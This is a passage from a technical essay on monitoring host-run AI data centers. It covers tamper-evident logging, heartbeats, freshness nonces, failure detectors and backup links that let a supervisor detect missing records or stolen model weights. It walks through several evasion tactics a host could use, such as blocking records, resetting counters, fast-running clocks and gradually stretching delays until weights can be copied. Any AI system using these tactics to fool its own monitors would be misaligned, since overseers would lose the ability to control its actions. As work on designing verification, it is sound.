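for each new entry, replaces the key as before, and erases the previous tag. An intruder who arrives after entry 8 finds only μ₈. To pass the log off as ending at entry 6 he needs μ₆, which the machine has erased. He cannot compute it either, because the hash does not run backwards and the old keys are gone.

Three other versions use public-key signatures, so anyone can check the log without a shared secret. On a 1.73-gigahertz laptop, the fastest took 5.55 milliseconds to sign an entry and update the key, and about 21 seconds to check 10,000 entries. At that rate, checking a day's 28,800 records from the invented site would take about a minute.

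A running tag is less convenient for a stream than for a stored log. If the network loses one of the day's 28,800 records, the tag no longer matches. The mismatch does not show which record is missing, so the supervisor still needs the numbers to identify it.

The tag also does not reveal that someone has cut the connection. If the source sends its latest tag with every record and the host blocks everything after record 6, the collector has six records and a tag that matches them. The tag helps when the collector sends the source a request containing a fresh random number and gets back a signed answer with the current tag. The collector can then check whether the stored log it receives is complete up to that moment.

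The other approach makes the end of the log predictable. Ma and Tsudik describe an earlier scheme by Bellare and Yee that ends each period with an entry giving the number of entries in that period. At the invented site, this could be an hourly entry with a count of about 1,200. The count entry can also go missing, but it is due on the hour, so its absence is a missed deadline.

Ma and Tsudik objected to making entries at a fixed rate because events come unevenly and the extra entries use up the machine's resources. This objection is fair for the implantable medical devices they mention, but it matters little for a data center.

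### Nitro

Nitro, the logging system Zhao and colleagues built, deals with truncation on machines that generate far more entries. It records *system calls*, the requests programs make to the operating system, such as opening a file, and a busy server can make enormous numbers of them.

KennyLoggings, the earlier system that tags each entry separately, stores its tags unencrypted next to the log. An intruder can delete the newest entries and put an older tag back in place of the current one, and the shortened log then passes the check. Nitro keeps a running tag in memory and saves an encrypted copy to storage from time to time:

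T_i = T_{i−1} ⊕ MAC(K_i, entry_i)

X_i = T_i ⊕ M_i

Here ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, T_i is the running tag, X_i is the saved copy, and M_i is a secret mask. Nitro derives new keys and masks from a secret state that it keeps overwriting. An intruder who finds X₆ in storage cannot recover T₆ without the mask, so he has no valid tag for a log that ends at entry 6.

An auditor who has the starting secrets can also use the saved copies to locate the damage. The auditor recomputes the tags from the beginning and looks for the last saved copy that matches. Everything the machine recorded up to that point is intact, even if someone altered or deleted later entries.

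Zhao and colleagues tested Nitro on virtual machines with 36 logical processor cores. They report that it performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems under heavy load, and 2 to 10 times better with everyday software such as the Firefox browser. In seven stress tests, Nitro lost 0 to 2.17 percent of the log data, while QuickLog2, which they chose as the best earlier system of this kind, lost 31 to 98 percent.

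The losses in these tests came from overload, not tampering, so a machine that no one has tampered with can still lose nearly everything it was supposed to record. If the machine drops an entry after adding it to the running tag, the tag fails to match, just as it would after a deliberate deletion, but if it drops the entry earlier, the tag still matches. One access record every three seconds would be far below such loads, but a supervisor who asked forty servers to report every system call might reach them.

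Nitro lets a remote collector that has the log and its current tag check that an intruder has not altered or cut off the entries from before the break-in, but it cannot force a host to hand over the log or the tag. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that software alone cannot stop an intruder from wiping the disk, and they too assume that the machine is trustworthy at the start.

### Working out what was due

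None of these methods determines which records a machine should have made. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reason about that. Its four authors all work at a security company in Chengdu. They apply their analytical model to cases they constructed and have not tested it on a running system, so it is best read as a careful set of definitions.

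The assessor first sets rules that state which events create an *obligation* to supply a record, who must supply it, what it must contain, and the deadline for it to reach a named verifier, which for a streaming site is the collector. An obligation exists from the moment of the event, even if nobody ever writes the record. At assessment time *t*, an obligation with deadline *d* is due if *d* ≤ *t*, and it is covered if the verifier holds at least one acceptable record for it.

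The verdict is *incomplete* if at least one obligation is known to be due and the assessor has established that the verifier holds no acceptable record for it, even if other questions remain open. The verdict is *complete* if every due obligation is covered and there are good grounds to think that the list of obligations leaves nothing out. Otherwise, the verdict is *unknown*.

*Complete* is the hardest of these to justify. The assessor cannot compile the list of obligations from the records that arrived, because every obligation on such a list would have a record.

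Which records were due also depends on what happened. If a server refuses a request to load the weights, only the request and the refusal need records. If it grants the request, the rules might also require a record from the storage system that hands over the file. Wu and colleagues warn that a missing storage record does not show that the server refused the request, so the assessor needs the record of the refusal before removing the storage record from the list of records due.

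They also distinguish three kinds of absence:

- *Retrieved-set absence* means that a search found no matching record. The search may have been too narrow, or the record may be in an archive that nobody searched, so this alone may leave the verdict at *unknown*.
- *Verifier-view absence* means that the assessor has checked everything the verifier holds that could contain the record. This supports a verdict of *incomplete*.
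- *Historical non-receipt* means that no acceptable record reached the verifier by the deadline. Establishing it takes a trustworthy history of arrivals.

A careless supervisor could accuse the host of withholding records that the collector itself deleted. For example, if the collector deletes records after ninety days, a record that arrived on time in March will be gone by July.

Establishing that a gap exists does not establish its cause. The source may not have detected the event, or may have detected it without writing a record. The record may also have been lost later, or stored but never sent.

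### A badge entry with no server login

Suppose someone uses a badge to enter the server room at 02:10, and no login record follows. Whether this is a gap depends on the rules. If they require a record within 60 seconds of every login, no record is known to be due, because the visitor may have come to replace a fan and never logged in. But the absence of a login record doesn't show that nobody logged in. Unless the supervisor has an independent list of logins, the claim that every login during the visit produced a record gets the verdict *unknown*.

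A supervisor who wants a clearer answer can write a different rule that requires, within 30 minutes of every entry, either a login record or a signed work order giving another reason for the visit. If a proper search of the collector shows that neither had arrived by 02:40, the verdict is *incomplete*. The supervisor has to adopt this rule beforehand, because almost any ordinary night would look suspicious under rules invented the next morning.

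Schneier and Kelsey mention door logs as one use for their scheme. If an intruder took over the door system at 03:00 and tried to rewrite the 02:10 entry, the scheme would expose the attempt. It would not show whether a login should have followed that entry.

### A record that arrives a day late

Record 304,950 is due by 14:08:30 on the eleventh day but arrives at 14:07:30 on the twelfth. An assessment at 14:09 on the eleventh day gives *incomplete*. An assessment at 14:09 on the twelfth gives *complete*, if nothing else is missing and the list of obligations is sound. Each verdict is correct at the time of its assessment, and the missed deadline stays on file.

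Wu and colleagues work through a similar case, in which a final report is due at time 30 but arrives at time 40. Their verdict is *incomplete* at 31 and *complete* at 41, but the source has still missed its deadline. The report carries a creation time of 25, but the deadline applies to when it arrives.

The collector can use the hash in record 304,951 to confirm that the late record is the original. But the supervisor has lost a day's warning, which is enough time to copy a one-terabyte file of weights more than a hundred times at 13 minutes per copy. If the collector stored only the source's timestamps, its log for that day would look perfect, so it must also keep its own arrival times and its earlier verdicts.

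### A reboot that resets the counter

Suppose the collector holds everything up to record 304,949. The host blocks the next ten records, 304,950 to 304,959, and then cuts the source's power just before 14:08:00. When the source restarts, it begins a new sequence at 1. It never produces record 304,960, which would have exposed the break, so the collector can never detect the tail loss from the sequence numbers alone.

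Under RFC 5848, message numbers restart at 1 after a reboot. Each signature block also carries a session number that should rise with every restart, so the collector can distinguish the new record 1 from the old one. A device that cannot guarantee this increase has to keep its session number at zero. Kelsey and colleagues caution that frequent reboots can make it impossible to verify the order of messages. A higher session number shows that the source restarted, but not how many messages it had created before then.

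If the collector has no other evidence, it marks the end of the old session as *unknown*. No particular record is known to be missing, but nothing shows that record 304,949 was the last. After a planned restart, a closing entry would show which record was last. A sudden power cut leaves no time to write one, whether the host or a storm caused it.

The source can avoid the problem by saving its latest number and hash to permanent memory before it sends each record. After a restart, it either continues the old numbering or includes the previous session's last number, 304,959, in its first new record. The collector can then detect that ten records are missing, and the verdict becomes *incomplete* once their deadlines have passed.

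### What an unbroken sequence shows

Suppose instead that 864,000 records arrive on time over thirty days, with no number missing and every hash in order. The source has proved its last number with a fresh signed statement, so there is no tail loss either. The supervisor can conclude that the collector has every record the source numbered. Some events may still be missing, because an event that someone kept from reaching the source would never have received a number.

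Better rules do not fully solve this. Wu and colleagues point out that a set of rules can leave out an important step, and the records can still satisfy every rule in the set. If the rules for the invented site require a record when a server loads the weights but not when a technician removes a backup disk, the site could receive a verdict of *complete* even though a disk was removed without a record.

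## Heartbeats and deadlines

To expose tail loss, a heartbeat has to carry a little more than a time and a signature.

At the invented site, each heartbeat also contains its own counter, the number of the latest record, and that record's hash. If the counter starts from zero at midnight on the first day, the heartbeat of 14:08:00 on the eleventh day is number 15,248. The latest record listed in it is number 304,959.

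Suppose the host drops records 304,950 to 304,959, beginning with the request to load the weights, and lets the heartbeat through. No later record has arrived, so the record numbers at the collector still run without a break. But the heartbeat shows that the source has created ten records the collector doesn't have. Each becomes a gap when its 60 seconds run out, the first at 14:08:30 and the last at 14:08:57. If the host drops the heartbeat too, it still leaves a gap, because the heartbeat was due at 14:08:00.

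If the ten records turn up later, the collector can use the hash in the heartbeat to check that they are the originals, just as it would use the hash in a later record.

The counter separates heartbeats that went missing on the way from heartbeats that the source never sent. If number 15,248 arrives and number 15,252 follows four minutes later, the source kept running and three heartbeats were lost. If the next to arrive after four minutes is number 15,249, either the source stopped for a while or the host held the message back. (Like the record number, the counter has to survive a restart.)

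A permanent loss of connection still leaves some uncertainty about the last records. If the connection fails at 14:08:59, the collector has evidence of every record up to 304,959 but not of the 20 that the source created after it. With a heartbeat every five seconds, the collector would lack evidence of at most two records.

### Showing that a message is new

A host can save heartbeats and release them later, so the collector has to check their age as well as their signatures. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334) describes three ways to establish that an attestation report is recent, and all three also work for heartbeats. In each, the receiver compares an estimated age with a limit set by its own policy.

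With a *timestamp*, the source signs the time on its own clock, and the collector accepts the message if

arrival time − timestamp < limit

The limit on a heartbeat's age has to cover normal transit time and the largest permitted difference between the two clocks. With a one-minute limit, the collector would reject a heartbeat that the host had held for half an hour. This method needs only one message in one direction, but it is no more reliable than the source's clock.

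A *nonce* is a random number used once, like the one the collector sends with each attestation request. The source cannot sign a number it has not yet received, so a reply that contains the nonce must be newer than the request. The collector checks that

arrival of the reply − sending of the request < limit

and takes both times from its own clock. Whether the host holds back the request or the reply, the delay adds to this difference. According to Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols*, current attestation technology commonly relies on nonces.

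A new signature can still cover old information, such as a measurement the source took at startup. If the source also signs how long ago it took the measurement, the collector can add that time to the round trip to get the measurement's maximum age. For example, if a reply arrives two seconds after the request and the source took the measurement 40 seconds before signing, the measurement is at most 42 seconds old, provided the source counts seconds correctly.

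With *epoch identifiers*, a separate server called the distributor sends a new identifier at regular intervals to both the source and the collector. The source puts the latest one it has received into every message. This suits a network of many devices because the collector does not have to store a separate nonce for each, but it is less precise. Suppose a new identifier goes out every five minutes and the collector accepts the current and the previous one, to allow for slow delivery. The host can then hold a message for up to ten minutes before the collector rejects it.

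The host can also interfere with the identifiers. If the distributor did not sign them, an attacker could keep everyone in one epoch forever. If the host drops them, the source keeps using an old one and its messages look stale. The IETF document treats delay as the hardest case. A transport protocol can detect dropping and reordering but not delay, and an attacker who delays the identifiers to the receiver can get old messages accepted as new. The invented site can avoid that by placing the distributor next to the collector. The host then controls only the branch to the source, where delays can only make the source's messages look older than they are.

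### When the host can influence the clock

Many of the isolated environments in today's chips have no clock of their own and must rely on an outside one they cannot trust. A host can set that clock ahead to hide a delay, or run it too fast to stockpile future heartbeats. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) lists a version of the second attack among known ones. The attacker manipulates a device's clock while its software is intact, then saves the resulting reports to use when the software is compromised.

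Suppose the host makes the source's clock run at double speed from noon. The source now produces two heartbeats per real minute, and the host forwards one, so each arrives at the time in its timestamp. By 13:00 the host has 60 unsent heartbeats, with valid signatures, consecutive counters and timestamps from 13:00 to 14:00. It can then disconnect the source and send one a minute for the next hour.

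The record rate can help reveal a fast clock. Engineers keep making requests at the normal pace, so if the source's clock runs at double speed, the source produces only 600 records per hour on that clock instead of 1,200. A more patient host could run the clock only 5 percent fast and take 20 hours to save up one hour of heartbeats. The rate would then fall only to about 1,143 records an hour.

Nonces prevent the host from passing off stored heartbeats as new ones, because a stored heartbeat cannot contain a number that the collector had not yet chosen when the heartbeat was made. The collector has to send them often. If it sends one an hour at a random moment, a host that disconnects the source for 13 minutes has a 78 percent chance of avoiding the nonce. The collector should instead send a nonce every minute, and the source should include the latest one it has received in its next heartbeat,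 even if that nonce is not new. A lost nonce then makes the one in the heartbeat a minute older but does not stop the heartbeat.

The clock is less of a problem if the source has a tamper-proof internal clock that merely shows the wrong time. The IETF document suggests measuring the difference between the two clocks with one nonce exchange, after which ordinary timestamps are enough.

### A slow sender and a dead one

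An overdue heartbeat may still arrive, or it may never come. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson studied programs that exchange messages with no upper limit on delay and no synchronized clocks. In such a system, one program cannot determine whether another has stopped or is just very slow.

Their theorem concerns a different task, in which several programs must agree on one of two answers. They proved that no fixed procedure can guarantee a decision if even one program may stop without warning, even though the network eventually delivers every message. The proof shows that some starting position leaves both answers possible, and that messages can always be delivered in an order that keeps both possible. A host that controls the network is well placed to choose such an order.

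A collector does not have to reach agreement with anyone, but it still cannot reliably tell a dead source from a delayed one. Suppose it declares a source dead after *T* minutes of silence. If the host delays a living source's messages by *T* + 1 minutes, the collector receives nothing during that time, just as it would from a dead source, and wrongly declares the living source dead, whatever the value of *T*. The collector could avoid this error by waiting longer than the maximum delay, but there is no maximum if the host can hold packets for as long as it likes.

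In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), Chandra and Toueg assumed that a failure detector will make mistakes and asked which ones a system can tolerate. *Completeness* means that the detector eventually suspects every program that has stopped. *Accuracy* limits how often it suspects one that is still running. A useful collector needs some of both, since it could be complete just by sounding its alarm permanently, or accurate just by never sounding it.

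They also describe a detector that adjusts its time limit. If a message arrives from a program marked as suspect, the detector removes the mark and waits longer next time. In many ordinary networks, this eventually stops false alarms. But a hostile host can exploit it by delaying messages on purpose. If the collector starts with a three-minute limit and adds a minute after each false alarm, eleven staged delays raise the limit to 14 minutes, which is long enough to copy a terabyte of weights. A supervisor who uses this method therefore needs to set a fixed maximum for the limit, however unreliable the network appears.

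Isis, an earlier system that Chandra and Toueg discuss, made wrongly suspected programs shut themselves down, which made the suspicion correct. A site that stops work when its link fails does much the same. Without such a rule, some alarms will be false, so the supervisor has to choose a deadline by weighing false alarms against the extra time a longer wait would give a thief.

### False alarms and bursts of loss

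Suppose the network loses 1 percent of the invented site's heartbeats, each independently. The chance of losing two given consecutive heartbeats is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. At 1,440 heartbeats a day, an alarm that sounds after two consecutive misses gives a false alarm about once a week. For three misses, the chance is one in a million, and a false alarm comes about once in 700 days. Waiting for the third miss delays the alarm by one minute but makes false alarms a hundred times rarer, which seems well worth the delay.

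It depends on independence, which real networks do not provide. A broken router or a rerouted cable usually affects many messages in a row. Let *p* be the share of heartbeats lost and *q* the chance that a lost heartbeat is followed by another loss. An alarm after *k* misses in a row then sounds falsely

1,440 × p × (1 − q) × q^(k−1)

times a day. The part before the last factor is the number of separate runs of losses per day, and the last factor is the share of runs that reach length *k*. For independent losses, *q* is simply *p*. The table keeps the overall loss at 1 percent and compares that case with one in which half of all losses are followed by another.

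| Misses before the alarm | Longest silence before the alarm | False alarms, independent losses | False alarms, *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 minutes | One a week | 3.6 a day |
| 3 | 3 minutes | One in 700 days | 1.8 a day |
| 4 | 4 minutes | One in 190 years | 0.9 a day |
| 5 | 5 minutes | One in 19,000 years | One in 2 days |
| 10 | 10 minutes | Practically never | One in 71 days |

With bursts, waiting an extra minute only halves the number of false alarms. The supervisor would have to wait ten minutes to get them down to about five a year.

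Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The φ Accrual Failure Detector*, measured heartbeat losses between continents. For one week in April 2004, a computer in Lausanne sent a heartbeat roughly every tenth of a second to a computer in Japan. Of 5,845,712 heartbeats, 5,822,521 arrived, a loss of about 0.4 percent. The 23,191 missing heartbeats fell into 814 bursts, an average of 28 per burst. The longest burst was 1,093 heartbeats, or nearly two minutes. If heartbeats had been lost independently at the 0.4 percent rate, even one run of four consecutive losses would have been unlikely during the week.

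The three longest of those outages lasted about 113, 85 and 64 seconds. If a site had been sending one heartbeat a minute, they would have had an 88, 41 and 7 percent chance, respectively, of covering two heartbeats. An alarm set to go off after two misses would therefore have produced about 1.4 false alarms that week, on average. If heartbeats had been lost independently at the same overall rate, it would have produced one every 44 days. None of the outages was long enough to cover three heartbeats, so the three-miss alarm would not have gone off. But the data cover only one connection for one week more than twenty years ago, and a single ten-minute failure would have set off that alarm.

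More frequent heartbeats do not solve the problem. If heartbeats were sent every five seconds and 1 percent were lost independently, an alarm set to sound after four misses would go off within 20 seconds and give a false alarm about once in 16 years. But the five longest bursts of loss between Lausanne and Japan each lasted more than 50 seconds and would have set off the alarm. When losses come in bursts, the number of seconds of silence allowed matters more than the number of heartbeats due in that time. A supervisor should therefore measure outages on the actual line for some months before setting a deadline, while remembering that the host may cause some of them.

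### The time needed to copy the weights

One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits. At 10 gigabits per second, copying it takes

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds,

or 13 minutes and 20 seconds. An alarm after three missed heartbeats sounds at most three minutes after the last one arrived, plus a few seconds' grace for transit. A thief who cut the link and started copying at the same moment would have 225 gigabytes by then, less than a quarter of the file. The supervisor would have about ten minutes left. That is plenty for an automatic response, but not for finding someone on another continent who can walk to the right rack.

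This margin depends on the speed of copying. At 100 gigabits per second, the whole file takes 80 seconds, so the thief finishes before the second heartbeat is due. Limiting the building's outside line to 1 gigabit per second would stretch the copying to more than two hours, but it would not slow a copy to another machine in the same building. The network between the racks is usually much faster.

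The host could try to stay below the threshold by restoring the link after two missed heartbeats. The next heartbeat would then include the latest record number, and the host would have to deliver the record of the request or leave a gap. Cutting the link briefly would therefore gain the host a few minutes, which is useful only if the copying can finish in that time.

### A level of suspicion in place of a yes or no

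A fixed deadline treats 179 seconds of silence as normal and 181 as an alarm. Hayashibara and colleagues proposed a detector that outputs a rising level of suspicion instead, and leaves it to the user to decide what to do at each level. They call the level φ (phi) and define it as

φ = −log₁₀ P(t)

where *t* is the time since the last heartbeat and P(t) is the estimated probability that a heartbeat arrives more than *t* after the previous one. If only one heartbeat in a hundred takes that long, φ is 2, and if only one in a thousand does, φ is 3.

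The detector estimates P from the arrival times of recent heartbeats, 1,000 of them in most of the experiments. It calculates the mean and standard deviation of the intervals between heartbeats and assumes that the intervals follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If the mean at the invented site is 60 seconds and the standard deviation is 2 seconds, φ reaches 1 after 62.6 seconds, 3 after 66.2 seconds and 8 after 71.2 seconds.

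A supervisor could have the collector send an extra nonce at a low level of suspicion, call the site's duty engineer at a higher one, and sound the full alarm at a higher one still. The detector is also in commercial use. Apache Pekko, a toolkit for programs that run on many machines, includes it as the *Phi Accrual Failure Detector*, with one heartbeat a second by default.

φ no longer gives a reliable probability once heartbeats get lost. With 1 percent loss, some intervals last two minutes, and the standard deviation rises to about 6.4 seconds. After two minutes of silence φ is then about 20, which implies a one in 10²⁰ chance of a silence that long. Such silences actually occur about 14 times a day, because the bell curve does not describe lost messages. In the Lausanne experiment, too, false suspicions caused by single losses fell away only at thresholds between 8 and 12. The detector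 otherwise performed much like an earlier one that adapts its deadline, so it was more flexible but not more accurate.

The larger weakness for a supervisor is that the detector learns from data the host supplies. Hazelcast's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector*, the manual page for another such product, explains that on a slow or unreliable network the mean and variance increase, so the detector waits longer before suspecting a failure. Suppose the host gradually makes delivery more irregular until heartbeats arrive in batches of six, once every six minutes. The mean interval is still 60 seconds, because five of every six intervals are zero and the sixth is six minutes, but the standard deviation has grown to 134 seconds. φ now reaches 8 only after about thirteen and a half minutes of silence, slightly longer than it takes to copy the weights. A fixed maximum silence prevents this, and the supervisor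 can also treat growing irregularity as a reason to ask questions.

### Heartbeats that detect physical tampering

Missing heartbeats can also reveal physical tampering with the device that sends them. To extract a signing key from a well-protected chip, an attacker usually has to switch the device off and take it apart, which interrupts its heartbeats. Researchers have built this idea into *collective remote attestation*, which checks a whole network of devices together instead of one at a time. Their schemes were meant for cheap networked devices, such as sensors scattered over a large area.

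DARPA (Device Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks, unrelated to the Pentagon's research agency) is an early heartbeat protocol that Ibrahim and colleagues published in 2016. Each device regularly sends a heartbeat that every other device must receive, verify and log. For 2,000 devices, that means about four million deliveries per round. Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer (2017) point out in *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* that one failed transmission makes the entire network count as compromised, and that the protocol cannot identify the device responsible.

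Their own protocol, SCAP, later published as SCAPI, replaces these many heartbeats with a shared secret that changes every period. One device, the leader, creates each new secret and passes it to its neighbors, which pass it on. To receive the next secret, a device must prove that it has the current one. A device that is absent for a whole period misses a secret and can't obtain any later one, so it drops out of the network's attestation reports.

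The period must be at most half as long as the shortest possible physical attack. A device holds at most two secrets, for the current period and the next. If an attacker removes the device during period 5, they may eventually extract the secrets for periods 5 and 6. An attack that lasts at least two periods ends in period 7 or later, when both secrets are out of date.

The overhead is small. On an 80-megahertz microcontroller, a key exchange took 48 milliseconds and encrypting a short message took a tenth of a millisecond. In a network arranged as a binary tree, a device transmits 104 bytes per period. In simulations based on these measurements, a new secret reached 500,000 devices in less than 1.7 seconds. A report on the state of the whole network took under two seconds, but one that identified each healthy device took about two and a half minutes.

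False alarms were more of a problem in poorly connected networks. Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer simulated devices moving at random over a square kilometer, with a radio range of 50 meters and a period of two and a half minutes. The protocol wrongly excluded a healthy device after an average of 2.4 days with 60 devices and 65 days with about 90. The main cause was a single device moving out of range, and the only remedy was a longer period.

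Ahmadi and colleagues reviewed 40 collective protocols and found three ways of detecting devices that have gone offline. DARPA and some others use heartbeats, SCAPI updates secrets, and a few protocols repeat the attestation at intervals too short for an attacker to complete a physical attack. Some combine these methods. HolA, for example, starts sending heartbeats only after a device has failed to take part in an attestation round.

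*SAFEd* (Visintin, Conti and Toffalini, 2019) describes a network whose devices check one another without a central verifier. It uses communication timeouts to detect physical attacks, so it does not need synchronized clocks. This would help at a site where the host runs the time server. But its threat model mostly excludes *denial of service*, in which an attacker blocks communication altogether, and that is the easiest attack for a host to carry out.

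SCAP accounts for an attacker who controls every message. Such an attacker can cut wires but cannot make a captured device pass as healthy, so the protocol still catches a device that has been away too long. But if the host unplugs a switch for one period, healthy devices behind it also miss the secret, so exclusion no longer suggests tampering. Ahmadi and colleagues note that many protocols count an unresponsive device as compromised, while others report the two separately. A supervisor of a host-run site needs a protocol that reports them separately.

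Other assumptions fail because the host also owns the building. SCAP requires at least one device to remain physically untouched, and more than half must be untouched for it to identify the compromised ones. That is reasonable for sensors spread over a city, but the host has all forty servers and the source in one room and can remove them together. The host can also reach the protected clock in each device. Without taking a device offline, it can attach measuring equipment and try to work out the key from the device's power use or radio emissions. Ahmadi and colleagues found that few protocols account for such attacks.

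A protocol like SCAP would still take few resources to run among the forty servers, and it would make it harder to remove one of them unnoticed. It also permits a longer deadline. Physical attacks on chips typically take hours to weeks in a specialized laboratory, so a one-hour deadline would tolerate most network faults and still catch many of those attacks. The protocol would not detect someone copying the weights from a running server, since that server never goes offline.

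## Second paths and retained copies

A second link often lets a collector tell a failed source from a delayed one, which it cannot do reliably with only one link. Suppose the invented site sends its heartbeats both over the fiber line and through a satellite terminal on the roof. Just before 14:09:00 on the eleventh day, data stops arriving over the fiber, but the 14:09:00 heartbeat arrives by satellite and lists record 304,979 as the latest. The source therefore has power and is still creating records, which rules out a blackout, a crashed source and a fire in the server room. The supervisor can now ask the host the much narrower question of why data is arriving by satellite but not by fiber.

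Other people can check the host's explanation for missing records. A cut undersea cable affects many customers, and the carrier will have a fault report with a time and a place. If the host's gateway failed, the host's other traffic should have stopped too. If only the supervisor's packets stopped, the host needs to give a better explanation.

The second path does not have to carry the whole stream. One 2,048-byte heartbeat a minute needs only

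2,048 × 8 ÷ 60 ≈ 273 bits per second,

and the record number and hash in it still show the collector which records exist. If the satellite link can also carry the padded stream of 16 kilobits per second, the host has to drop record 304,950 on both routes to suppress it. Both links should run all the time. A backup that starts only in an emergency may have been broken for months, and the host could have broken it.

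### What the host state controls on each route

A route that is independent of the host company may still depend on the host state. A satellite link avoids the ducts and the gateway, but the state licenses radio spectrum, so it can refuse or later withdraw permission for the terminal. It can also jam the signal. The host has simpler methods, such as blocking the antenna's view of the sky with a metal container. Most of these acts leave some trace, because other receivers can detect jamming and a withdrawn license is an official decision that someone has to defend.

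A second carrier protects against one carrier's mistakes, such as a badly configured router. It protects less well against digging that cuts cables, since competing carriers often rent space in the same duct and enter a building through the same wall. If both lines start at the host's gateway, the host can stop both there. A host state can also give both carriers the same order, especially if it holds large stakes in them, as the UAE does in its two national carriers.

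A collector could be placed in an embassy inside the host's country. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, the host state's agents may not enter an embassy without consent, and the state must let the embassy communicate freely with its capital. But the line from the data center to the embassy would still cross the host's territory, and under the convention the embassy may install a radio transmitter only with the host state's consent. The developer would also need its government's help, and a host that dislikes foreign monitoring may object more strongly if the cable ends at an embassy.

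A courier could collect the records on a memory card every week, which needs neither spectrum nor ducts. At 2,048 bytes a record, the invented site produces 59 megabytes of records a day and 21.5 gigabytes a year, so even a year's records fit on one card. However, the host controls the gate and the state controls the visas, so either could keep the courier out. A weekly card also arrives too late to stop a copy that takes 13 minutes, so it mainly helps the supervisor work out afterwards what happened.

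The host also controls the electricity. If the source and the satellite terminal together draw 150 watts, a suitcase-sized battery of 3.6 kilowatt-hours keeps them running for a day. The source can then report by satellite that the mains have failed, so the recipient can tell a blackout from a cut data line.

A state determined to stop the site's reporting can still defeat all these measures, but it would have to do several things at about the same time and involve more people who might talk about it.

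### Links that fail together

Suppose each of two links is down 1 percent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If they fail independently, both are down for 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, which is 53 minutes a year. But some causes, such as a power failure or a flooded duct, stop both links at once. Engineers call these *common-cause failures*. If *p* is the share of time each link is down and β is the fraction of that downtime with a shared cause, both links are down for roughly

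βp + ((1 − β)p)²

of the time.

| Share of downtime with a common cause (β) | Both links down, per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 53 minutes |
| 1 percent | 1.7 hours |
| 10 percent | 9.5 hours |
| 50 percent | 44 hours |
| 100 percent | 88 hours |

Even if the links share only a tenth of their downtime, the site can send nothing for more than ten times as long as it would if the links failed independently. A third link exposed to the same causes would cut the 9.5 hours only to 8.8, because the shared causes account for nearly all of that time. Moving one link to a separate power supply and duct would probably help more.

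The table covers accidental failures. If the host wants to stop the records, it matters most whether one decision can stop both links. One decision can do so if both links pass through the same gateway, even if they rarely fail together by accident.

### Records that stay on site

A second path may be too slow to carry the full records, and it may also fail. In either case, missing records can be filled in later from a *retained copy*, which is a protected copy kept on site. The source writes each record to sealed storage as well as sending it, and the host provides the stored record when the supervisor asks for it.

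Suppose the fiber fails just after the 14:08:00 heartbeat and works again at 20:08:00. In those six hours the source creates 7,200 records, numbered 304,960 to 312,159. They take up 14.7 megabytes, so a one-megabit-per-second line can deliver them in two minutes. The collector checks them against the hash in the 20:08:00 heartbeat, and if the hash chain matches, an honest host has repaired the gap.

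If the fiber was the only link, no hash of those 7,200 records left the building during the outage. A host that had extracted the signing key could have spent the six hours writing a different history, then committed itself to the false version when the line came back. Satellite heartbeats prevent this by sending a fresh hash abroad every minute. Each hash covers all the earlier records in the chain, so the host could rewrite at most the latest 20 records.

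A hash sent in advance is called a *commitment*, because it binds the host to one version of a record without revealing its contents. Cankaya (2026) designs a monitoring system around commitments in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The paper assumes that two rival states want to check each other's data centers. The host sends only signed hashes abroad and keeps the readable data. The supervisor can later pick any hash and demand the data behind it. If the data are missing or do not match the hash, the host fails the challenge outright.

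If a host has not sent a record's hash abroad, it can claim that the missing record never existed. Once the hash is abroad, the host has to admit that the record existed and then produce it, explain its loss, or refuse. A refusal is therefore more informative than a missing record that has no hash abroad, although an honest host can still lose a record when a disk fails.

### How long to keep them, and who guards them

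Records must be kept for longer than the slowest method of collecting them takes. With quarterly inspections and a six-week wait for a visa, 19 weeks can pass before an inspector reaches the site. A copy that the host may delete after 90 days could be gone by then. Keeping records for a year would leave time for a dispute, and storing 21.5 gigabytes costs little.

Storage is a larger problem if the host must keep all the traffic of an AI cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates the storage needed for 100,000 AI chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, with 200 bytes of data sent per token. A year's output would be 1,260 petabytes, which would fill 45,000 disks of 28 terabytes each. At €500 a disk, the total is €22.5 million, which the paper puts at less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center.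 The paper considers this an upper bound, since compression and more efficient packaging could cut the volume by several orders of magnitude.

Privacy may limit the storage period more than cost does. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that users' prompts may contain medical data or state secrets, and suggest keeping such data for perhaps only days, especially if no discrepancies appear. They also propose encrypted storage in a physically secure building, possibly in the data owner's country. Access records contain account names and file names rather than what people typed, so they are less sensitive and a longer storage period is easier to justify.

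The hash already protects the retained copy against changes, so the guard has to prevent its destruction. Who should guard it depends on how the agreement treats missing records. If every loss counts against the host, the host has reason to look after the disks and make backups. If disk failures are excused, the supervisor needs a sealed cabinet, a camera and preferably a second copy somewhere else. An embassy or a third-country custodian accepted by both sides could keep that copy.

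### Comparing what the collectors hold

Hashes sent abroad commit the host to one history only if every supervisor receives the same hashes. Suppose the host has extracted the signing key and wants to rent chips to a customer that the exporting government has barred. The developer charges for each use of its model, so it expects to see the customer's activity. The host could send the developer a stream that includes this activity and send the government a stream that omits it. Both streams would have valid signatures and no missing sequence numbers.

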